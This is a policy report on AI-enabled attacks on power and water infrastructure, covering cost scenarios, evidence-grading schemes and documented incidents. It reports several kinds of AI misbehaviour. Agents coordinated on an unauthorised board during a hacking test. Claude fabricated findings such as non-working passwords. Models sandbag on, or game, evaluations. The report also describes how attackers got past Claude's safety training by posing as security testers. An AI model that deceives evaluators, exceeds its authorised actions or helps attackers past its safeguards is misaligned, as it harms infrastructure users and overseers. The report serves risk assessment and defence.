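In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario about as large as GovAI's. In it, hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 north-eastern states and Washington, D.C. The cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. Lloyd's also estimated that insurers would face claims of $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion.

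Fortune (2015) gives the length of the $243 billion blackout as about four days. At that length, the blackout would cost about $650 per person per day, which is more than four times GovAI's $143 and far more than the average American produced in a day.

Most of the difference probably comes from what Lloyd's counted. For a middle version of the scenario, Tomes reports $130 billion in direct losses and $544 billion once Lloyd's added wider economic effects over five years, so direct losses were about a quarter of the total. If the same share applies to the $243 billion version, its direct losses would be about $58 billion, or $156 per person per day. That is close to GovAI's figure, even though Lloyd's used 2015 prices.

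How hard the attack looks also depends on what is counted. At Lloyd's $650 per person per day, a week-long blackout would need to affect only about 22 million people to cost $100 billion. That is still thousands of times more disruption than Ukraine suffered in 2015, but it might require hitting far fewer targets.

Lloyd's also assumes an easier attack. In its scenario, hackers plant malicious software that reaches more than 70 generators because the generators' control rooms share a common design, according to JD Supra's *Lloyd’s Report Highlights Risk of Cyberattacks on National Power Grid*. The software stays hidden for months, and in July, when demand peaks, it damages 50 of the generators in quick succession. Fifty is within GovAI's "dozens to hundreds", so the two studies roughly agree on how many machines the attackers must hit. But Lloyd's assumes that one piece of software can reach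 them all, which removes most of the coordination that GovAI considers the main obstacle. Lloyd's had experts design and review the attack but published only an outline for security reasons, so outsiders can't check that assumption.

Tomes took Lloyd's damage figures as a plausible starting point, though he suspected they were too high, and asked how anyone could carry out such an attack. He doubted that losing generators would be enough, since operators might restore supply from reserves and undamaged plants within a day. He therefore considered a second possibility, in which operators could restart parts of the grid but hesitate because they no longer trust their equipment. This would require less physical damage, but the blackout's length would depend on how frightened and confused the operators were, which is very hard to estimate.

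| | Lloyd's | Tomes | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A designed attack | Lloyd's damage figures | $100 billion of damage |
| How attackers reach enough sites | Shared control-room design | Intrusions at many sites | Coordinated attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets |
| Why the power stays off | 50 or more damaged generators | Damage, or operators' fear of more damage | Damage, or a cascade that attackers sustain |
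| Cost per person per day | About $650, including indirect losses | Not estimated separately | About $143 |

Tomes concluded that the attack was highly improbable and that the AI models of the time were far from capable of providing enough help. He called these conclusions, which came from a two-week research project, tentative. His assessment of AI is now more outdated than his assessment of the grid. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of his examples, solved 2.5% of professional-level hacking challenges, whereas Claude Mythos scored 73% on a different set of expert-level contests that CSIS cited.

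### If AI agents supply the coordination

The main constraint GovAI identifies is a shortage of organised, skilled labour, and AI agents might supply that labour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI programs could search for weaknesses without tiring, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on several targets at once, so individuals could cause disruption that once required a government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take control of the entire internet, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* article.

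There is some evidence that agents can work together on this scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, which the Center for AI Safety covered in its newsletter. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and shared messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents coordinated a lot without human managers, but they attacked only one technology company's computers. A grid attack would involve many separate companies and machinery that behaves differently at each site.

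An AI model that makes each intrusion somewhat more reliable could make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose that attackers try to damage 70 generators and need to succeed with at least 50, as in Lloyd's scenario, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the attackers reach 50 only about 3% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, they reach 50 about 97% of the time.

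However, the attempts would not be independent. If one utility found the intruders, it could warn the others, and the whole operation might collapse. Conversely, one flaw in widely used equipment could give the attackers access to many sites at once.

Extra labour also wouldn't remove every obstacle. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complex secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts. Agents could help most directly with the shortage of experts. An attacker can't easily rehearse a regional blackout, and predicting its effects requires detailed knowledge of the particular grid. The Carnegie Mellon researchers' complaint about outdated maps suggests that even people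 working in the open often lack that knowledge.

Solar panels and batteries could make a coordinated attack on the grid harder or easier. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that they can make the grid more resilient because an attacker has to disrupt far more targets. But it also notes that energy companies increasingly control many of these small sources together. If one company controls 10,000 batteries, an attacker may need to get into only one network to disrupt them all.

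The security firm Gridlock modelled this kind of risk. It estimated that compromising around 400 battery units could black out all of Britain and cost £2 billion to £10 billion, and that an attack on Texas's batteries could cost $12 billion to $65 billion, according to Batteries International. That is roughly $40 to $200 per person in Britain and $400 to $2,100 per person in Texas, which has some 30 million people, so the firm must have assumed much longer outages or much wider losses in Texas. These estimates are a reason to study the risk, but they don't establish how large it is.

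Defenders would have agents too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that smaller organisations with little money or expertise, which run much of the country's critical infrastructure, would gain the most from using AI for defence. It also warns against replacing human operators with AI, because people stand between an attacker and the machinery and can help restore service after an attack, as the crews in Ukraine did.

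### When should the scenario trigger safeguards?

GovAI concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor threshold for deciding when an AI model needs costly safeguards against such an attack. Its reasons differ depending on the attacker.

A model that let lower-skilled attackers black out 100 million people would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so a company that waited for this capability before acting would probably have waited too long. This would hold even if AI agents coordinated the attack, because agents that can run a complex campaign against hundreds of sites would be dangerous in many other ways. The Center for AI Safety takes a similar view of AI that could attack critical infrastructure on its own from start to finish, and compares it to nuclear weapons. The argument depends on companies having good thresholds for those other dangers.

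The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. GovAI thinks that fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. The exception for active conflict is important, because hackers caused the Ukrainian blackouts during a war and the Caracas blackout came during a military raid. Tomes describes a reported American plan, Nitro Zeus, to disable parts of Iran's grid and other systems if nuclear diplomacy failed. The chance of a state attack on the US grid therefore depends heavily on the chance of a war.

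AI could also weaken deterrence. If only about five states can black out a region, the victim has few suspects. There are more suspects if AI spreads the ability, and *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorists and other non-state groups may fear retaliation less than governments do. The actors to watch are therefore those between GovAI's two extremes, such as mid-tier states or well-funded groups, which may lack the ability today but have less reason to hold back.

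GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold because an attack on that scale appears qualitatively easier. The arithmetic supports this, since at $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. The shorter outage would require attackers to trigger a huge cascade but not to sustain it. The 2003 blackout, which was accidental, may have cost about $10 billion.

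Attackers might also prefer a smaller attack. In the sabotage scenarios by Murray and colleagues, a state wants to be able to cause billions of dollars of losses during a future crisis without doing so much damage that the United States would be certain to retaliate. The targets are a utility with about 500,000 customers and one with 7 to 9 million, and in one version about a million customers lose power. At GovAI's rate and 2.5 people per customer, that outage would cost about $360 million a day, and losses would reach $10 billion after four weeks.

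If a $10 billion attack is more than ten times as likely as a $100 billion one, it accounts for more expected damage. Some security specialists would focus on smaller attacks anyway. Antena 3 reported that Robert Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos, is among those who say theoretical catastrophes distract from the AI-assisted attacks already under way.

The lower threshold also has drawbacks. Even a $10 billion blackout would involve about 1,200 times as many person-hours without power as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, so past attacks are little help in judging which AI capabilities would make one possible. A company that sets the threshold too low could restrict models that utilities would use to find and fix their own weaknesses.

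## How evidence for a claim is graded

Scenarios of catastrophic attacks mix claims with very different levels of support. Hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015, and investigators worked out how. The claim that AI agents could coordinate intrusions at a hundred power stations is a conjecture. An evidence grade rates how well the evidence supports a claim, not how likely or serious the claimed event is.

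Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and doctors all have schemes for grading evidence. None was built for AI-enabled cyberattacks, but two false alarms at American utilities show which errors each can help catch.

### Two false alarms

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician found in the control system's logs that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months before the failure. The state's intelligence centre, which pools reports from police and federal agencies, concluded that hackers had stolen a password and destroyed the pump. A security consultant who had read the centre's report told the press, and newspapers reported that this might have been the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

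Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion. The login belonged to a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had checked it at the district's request while on holiday in Russia. His username was in the log next to the Russian address, but nobody phoned him before the centre issued its report.

The Vermont case began on 29 December 2016, when the US government published traces of Russian hacking, including internet addresses, so that companies could search for them. The next day Burlington Electric found a match on one laptop and told the authorities. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The laptop was not connected to the grid's control systems, and the *Post* corrected its story. Three days later it reported that an employee had set off the alert by checking his Yahoo email. Computers elsewhere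 in the country had contacted the same address, and officials had no evidence that Russia had targeted the utility.

### Rating the source and the information

The Admiralty code takes its name from British naval intelligence, which used it in the Second World War. Security teams still use it to label reports about hackers. It grades each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Admiralty Scale*, a version for threat-sharing software, lists the letters and numbers as follows.

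| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The analyst has to choose the letter and the number independently, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a rating, not that there is reason for doubt, so they aren't the lowest grades on the scale.

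An analyst who received the Illinois report might have rated the state centre B, but that rating was doubtful, because a centre can be usually reliable about crime and know very little about water pumps. The information deserved a 3 at best, and probably a 6. Federal intelligence officials and national newspapers soon repeated the story, which might have tempted the analyst to give it a 1, but they all relied on the same log entry and so had confirmed nothing.

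The code can underrate accurate early reports of a new kind of attack, a weakness that matters for catastrophes. Analysts traditionally rate an item 5, or "improbable", if it clashes with earlier reports or with a target's known behaviour, and the first attack of a new kind clashes with known behaviour by definition.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Admiralty code rates single reports, whereas an intelligence assessment draws a conclusion from many. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for such conclusions in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive separates likelihood, the chance that an event happens, from confidence, which concerns the basis for that judgement.

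British analysts also rate likelihood and confidence separately. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "probability yardstick" for likelihood and a rating of high, moderate or low for confidence. The confidence rating depends on the information available, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has its own likelihood scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

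| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
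| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can mean different probabilities on different scales. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC.

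The top row is the biggest problem for rare catastrophes. A British analyst could call a $100 billion attack a "remote chance" whether its yearly probability was 0.01% or 5%, although the expected loss is $10 million a year in the first case and $5 billion in the second. Analysts of catastrophic attacks therefore need numerical probabilities, or at least bands that distinguish one in 100 from one in 10,000.

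ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", readers can easily mistake "high confidence" for a measure of how unlikely the attack is. The rule has not ended the confusion. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a college for American intelligence staff, agencies defined confidence differently, most assessments seemed to default to "moderate", and the same factors determined both ratings. The paper's example of a nonsensical pairing was a judgment, made with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

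That criticism is right about extreme claims, because anyone who is almost certain of an invasion must think the evidence is good. But likelihood and confidence don't always move together. "A remote chance, with low confidence" makes sense for an event that has never happened and that nobody has studied much. A water utility given that rating should keep checking, because the estimate is low today but could rise a lot next month.

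The ODNI rule most useful for the Illinois case requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and to state any assumption their argument depends on. The information was that someone had logged in from Russia in June and that a pump had failed in November. The judgement that hackers destroyed the pump depended on two assumptions, that nobody with permission to log in had been in Russia and that the June login was connected to the November failure. Writing down the first assumption makes it easier to see that a phone call could check it.

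### Evidence and agreement

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to help choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow some flexibility in this step, but more evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence. Authors must also provide a "traceable account", which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the rating.

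The Illinois story had high agreement and limited evidence. Under the IPCC's rules, that combination doesn't automatically receive a confidence level, and evidence is strongest when several independent lines of it are consistent. The newspapers, the consultant and the state centre agreed because they shared a source. Reports on AI-enabled attacks can likewise agree because they all cite one company's blog post.

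The IPCC is stricter than the intelligence agencies about when to give a probability. It should give a likelihood only when it has high or very high confidence in it. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, it should report only that. It also may not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". Applied to catastrophic AI-enabled attacks, these rules would remove most published probabilities. That seems too strict for someone who has to set a budget and will use some number anyway, but it is a good standard for deciding which numbers belong in a headline.

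When one finding depends on another, IPCC authors consider grading the cause and the effect separately, a practice that also applies to cyberattack scenarios almost unchanged. If attackers stopped a city's water pumps for a week and staff couldn't restart them, the taps would almost certainly run dry. But there may be very little evidence that AI would let the attackers stop the pumps. A single grade for the whole scenario would hide this difference.

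### Starting from the design of the study

Medicine's main scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Other studies of treatments start at low, since the people who were treated may have differed from the rest in ways nobody measured.

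Reviewers then adjust the starting level. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* lists five reasons to lower it: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, imprecise results, indirect evidence (for instance, from patients unlike those the claim is about), and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. Three things can raise the level for a well-run study that wasn't randomised: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining biases that would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

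The evidence for the Vermont claim is too indirect to support it, because the laptop was outside the grid's control network. The claim also lacked a comparison with how often utilities without intruders find a match for a listed address. In a hypothetical example, one utility in 1,000 has Russian intruders. Every utility with intruders finds a match, and so do 5% of the others. A search of all 1,000 would find one real case and about 50 false ones, so a utility with a match would have roughly a 2% chance of having intruders.

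Evidence can be trustworthy without a comparison group if the outcome rarely has another cause. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. It had no untreated group, but its rate of bowel perforations, 0.85 per 1,000, was trustworthy because perforations almost never happen on their own within a given month. The same reasoning applies to cyber incidents. Pumps often burn out without hackers, so a burnt-out pump is poor evidence of an attack. Workers in Ukraine in 2015 saw a cursor open one circuit breaker after another by itself, which is much better evidence because it has hardly any innocent explanation.

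### What changes when the claim is about AI

Randomised trials are scarce in this field. Researchers can give half a group of volunteers an AI model and test whether that half breaks into a practice network faster, but they can't assign models to criminals and count the victims. If analysts copied GRADE's starting levels, almost every claim about real attacks would start at low and many would drop to very low. Those grades would be accurate, but they would barely separate a confirmed attack from a rumour.

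Unlike diseases, attackers also hide deliberately. ODNI tells analysts to consider "denial and deception" when they describe a source, but GRADE has no equivalent. A login that appears to come from Russia could be a Russian spy, a holidaymaker, or a criminal elsewhere who rented a Russian server. Recorded incidents probably also over-represent clumsy attackers, because victims never notice some of the skilled ones.

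Confirming that an attack was AI-enabled usually requires evidence from both the company that runs the model and the victim. The company can see what the attacker asked the model to do, but often can't see what happened at the target. The victim can see the damage, but often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the code. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer, no company has a record of the requests.

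Much of the available evidence comes from interested parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. Guyatt and colleagues suspect unpublished results when the evidence is a set of small, industry-funded studies, and the same suspicion is reasonable here. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

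The direction of the bias is hard to guess, though. A security firm sells more protection if attacks look frightening. An AI developer may want to hide misuse, or may publicise it to show how capable its model is and how well it monitors its customers. A reader can ask whether anyone without a stake in a company's claim has checked it, but can't correct for the bias by treating every such claim as exaggerated.

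### A working ladder

The ranking of evidence below combines the schemes above and has no official standing. No government or standards body appears to have published a similar ranking for AI risk. The most similar method is perhaps the one in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), in which assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate and choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude.

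| Rung | Example | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently confirmed incident | The 2015 blackout in Ukraine | Attackers did this at least once, against real defenders | How often it will happen; whether AI made a difference |
| Single-source incident report | An AI company's account of hackers using its model | An informed party believes that it happened | That the account is complete or the damage real |
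| Realistic test | A model attacks a replica of a utility's network | What the model can do in stated conditions | That anyone would try it, or that alert defenders would fail |
| Benchmark | Claude Mythos's 73% in simulated hacking contests | How good a model is at one skill, compared with others | That the skill is enough for a whole attack |
| Expert judgement | The former officials whom Axios interviewed | What experienced people expect, sometimes from secret knowledge | That their expectation is right |
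| Argument alone | Dubber and Lazar's runaway military agent | That the events are possible if certain assumptions hold | That the assumptions do hold |

The rungs are starting points, like GRADE's, and claims move up or down for the same kinds of reasons. Suppose a developer reports that its model took over a replica water plant in three of ten attempts. The claim starts at "realistic test". It moves down because the developer tested its own product and because ten attempts are so few that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It moves down further if the replica had no staff to notice anything odd. It moves up if earlier models always failed and success rises steadily with the computing time allowed, which is equivalent to a dose effect.

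Tests can understate or overstate an AI model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test may underperform and score too low, while one that finds a loophole can score well without having the skill being tested. Benchmarks are also simplified so that anyone can run them. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly measured a model's general ability.

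How types of evidence rank also depends on the claim. An incident is the best evidence that an attack can happen, but it is weak evidence of uplift (how much AI adds to what attackers can do), because nobody knows what the same hackers would have done without AI. A good test with a comparison group is better evidence of uplift, even though it ranks lower overall. Because models improve within months, a recent test may also be a better guide to next year than a confirmed attack from two years ago.

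A scenario shouldn't get a higher grade than its weakest essential step. In the water utility's scenario, deceptive emails get the top grade because many confirmed intrusions began with one. The assumption that AI would help attackers understand the control system much faster may rest on a benchmark or only on an argument, so the whole scenario gets that assumption's lower grade.

Careful reviewers can disagree about a grade. Guyatt and colleagues describe medical reviews that differed in whether one, two, or three problems were enough to rate a study as seriously flawed. They consider a threshold of one or two defensible and ask reviewers to state and explain their choice. Analysts of AI-enabled attacks should do the same, because readers can't easily challenge a grade without knowing the reason for it.

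### Acting before the evidence is strong

A claim about a new kind of attack can reach the ladder's top two rungs only after someone has reported the attack. A government that waited for that level of evidence would act after the first catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

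Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence leads people to systematically neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would go well about 5% of the time (0.72⁹).

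They add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They also criticise an article in which 17 researchers argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. They say five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. This is a reason to read the article with care, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, since a rule that is expensive and hard to reverse does need better support than one that isn't.

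The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mostly want rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for companies to document and disclose what they know about risks. Such rules would burden companies less than a ban and would raise the evidence grades of claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill for lack of empirical support, likewise counts prediction and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. The disagreement is harder to resolve for steps that can't wait for better evidence. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a required disclosure of the danger a month later doesn't help much.

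The best reply to the objection is that a grade informs a decision without setting how much proof the decision needs. In GRADE, reviewers already rate the evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, from MAGICapp, a maker of software for medical guidelines, describes five situations in which weak evidence can justify a strong recommendation. In one, the World Health Organization strongly recommended an antiviral drug for avian influenza on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because the disease was often fatal and there was no good alternative. Another arises when a treatment might cause catastrophic harm.

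*Core GRADE 7* advises that recommendations based on low-certainty evidence should be conditional except in special circumstances. Guideline panels seem to make exceptions fairly often. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites earlier studies in which 12% to 50% of recommendations were stronger than the evidence would normally allow.

The medical exceptions don't settle what to do about AI, because two panels could accept the same grade for the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, depending on what they count as the treatment. If the treatment is releasing a powerful model, possible catastrophic harm is a reason to advise against release. If the treatment is restricting the model, the benefit is uncertain but the harm is definite, because utilities lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses. MAGICapp also lists that combination, and its guidance is to recommend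 against the treatment, which here would be the restriction.

For many decisions, a break-even calculation can show how much evidence is needed. Suppose a water utility can keep its staff trained to run the pumps by hand for $200,000 a year, and the training would prevent a $50 million loss if attackers stopped the pumps. The training pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 0.4%. An argument and a few expert opinions may be enough to support that estimate, and if they turn out to be wrong, the utility can cancel the training the next year. A restriction that costs the economy $5 billion a year and prevents a $50 billion loss would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of that loss were above 10%, which an argument alone can't establish.

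## What the evidence on AI-enabled infrastructure attacks supports

People who warn about AI and infrastructure often claim together that AI speeds up known attack methods, gets attackers into control systems, and makes a catastrophe possible. Evidence for one claim does little to support the next. By October 2026, investigations of real attacks supported the claim about speed. The claim about control systems rested mainly on one government advisory and a few laboratory tests, and the claim about catastrophe still rested on argument and expert opinion.

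### AI speeds up known methods

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

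The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They picked the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude did most of the remaining work with hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic puts Claude's share at 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work.

Anthropic inferred this figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. The human share of the time was between 1% and 14%, but a person's decision to break into a government agency may matter more than hours of scanning. "Tactical" work also seems to exclude choosing the targets and building the software that directed Claude,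 both of which people did.

Outsiders could check very little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could search for in their own networks. Security researchers criticised the company for this at the time. The account is a single-source incident report on the evidence ladder.

Some details are easier to believe because they make Anthropic's own product look worse. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (Axios, December 2025) also described fully autonomous attacks as out of reach.

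Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. The GTG-1002 case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professional. The case instead supports the claim that AI can save a capable group a lot of labour.

The evidence for a later campaign in Mexico is stronger because investigators recovered the attacker's own files. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security found the files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help with the part concerning a water utility in Monterrey. For Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, analysts examined more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

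Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line script, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. Another of Claude's programs, for controlling hacked machines, went from basic to professional within two days. Dragos found no new methods but judged that AI had cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours.

OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a statement reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*. It said that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the hacked systems, and that it had banned the accounts. It also said that other companies' models had carried out the attack itself. OpenAI has an interest in making that last claim but not in admitting that its own model was used, so the admission is useful corroboration.

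Two security firms and an AI developer support the claim that AI did technical work in a real campaign, which is about as good as public evidence in this field gets. The evidence that AI made the attacker faster is a step weaker, because Dragos based its figure of "days or weeks" on its experience with other attacks.

Not every later account of the case strengthens the evidence. Expert Insights' *Anthropic's Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* cites Dragos but dates the breach to late 2024 and attributes it to a named hacking group. Dragos dates the breach to January 2026 and says the attacker is unknown.

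### Two claims that failed

It is much harder to establish how common AI-enabled attacks are. In a 2025 working paper, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security attributed about 80% of the ransomware attacks they studied to AI. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper showed no evidence for presenting almost every major ransomware gang as an AI user. MIT took the paper down that autumn.

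The figure was doubtful from the start, because the researchers would have needed records from the gangs or from the companies whose models the gangs used.

The other failed claim concerned PromptLock, which the Slovak security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found a sample but no victim. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was a prototype they had built to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack. They had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during testing. ESET corrected its account, but Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an otherwise sceptical article, still lists PromptLock among "troubling developments" without mentioning where it came from.

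The correction changed PromptLock's evidence grade. It is still a laboratory demonstration that a model can do parts of a ransomware attack, but it is not evidence that criminals use AI to run ransomware. The 80% figure can't be graded as evidence at all, because it lacks a sound way of identifying AI-driven attacks.

### AI and control systems in real attacks

The attack on the Mexican water utility is also the best-documented case of AI helping an attacker look for a way into operational technology (OT). After the attacker broke into the utility's office network, Claude surveyed the network and, without being told to look for industrial systems, identified a server that connected them to the office systems. It assessed the server as potentially important, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got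 any further.

This supports the fairly narrow claim that AI can show an attacker a possible route to control systems that the attacker wasn't looking for. Dragos says the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of such systems. That may be because the attacker had none, or because Claude did the work before the attacker needed any.

Dragos also says that it doesn't currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks and would gain from overstating the threat, which makes this statement more credible. The same interest is a reason for caution about its advice that utilities need more monitoring. Rahul Powar, the head of the security firm Red Sift, went much further in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, saying that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero".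 But a login page was enough to stop the attack in Monterrey.

The strongest evidence that attackers have used AI-written tools on controllers comes from the US government. On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency and four other agencies issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a warning about programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and motors. According to the warning, attackers search for poorly protected Siemens controllers and use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring software, to read and change data on them. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption.

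If the agencies are right, AI-written scripts have already reached control systems. But these controllers were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks, and some had little or no password protection, so the attackers could skip the work that the Monterrey attacker failed at. The advisory is therefore good evidence about badly protected equipment but much weaker evidence about a well-run power station.

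Five agencies signed the advisory. They report no confirmed disruption, name no attacker and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may all be relying on the same evidence, so an analyst should treat the advisory as one well-placed source. The agencies describe an attack on poorly protected controllers as a "high-probability" scenario but don't give a number or a date.

The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University summarised the advisory as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Press coverage made the activity sound further along than it was. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, which covered the same advisory, describes hackers in its headline as hitting American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

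Hackers disrupted utilities in 2026, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports attacks on water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, with effects that included flooding and loss of water pressure. It also reports that hackers took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. According to TechRadar, a July attack with signs of Iranian involvement hit the operational technology (OT) of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) introduces a warning about AI with the recent attacks on American water systems and the British plant.

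Without evidence that AI was involved, these attacks belong in the baseline against which AI's marginal risk is measured. They show that attackers can already cause physical disruption at weakly protected sites. AI therefore adds less capability at such sites, but anything that lets attackers work faster could multiply the number of victims.

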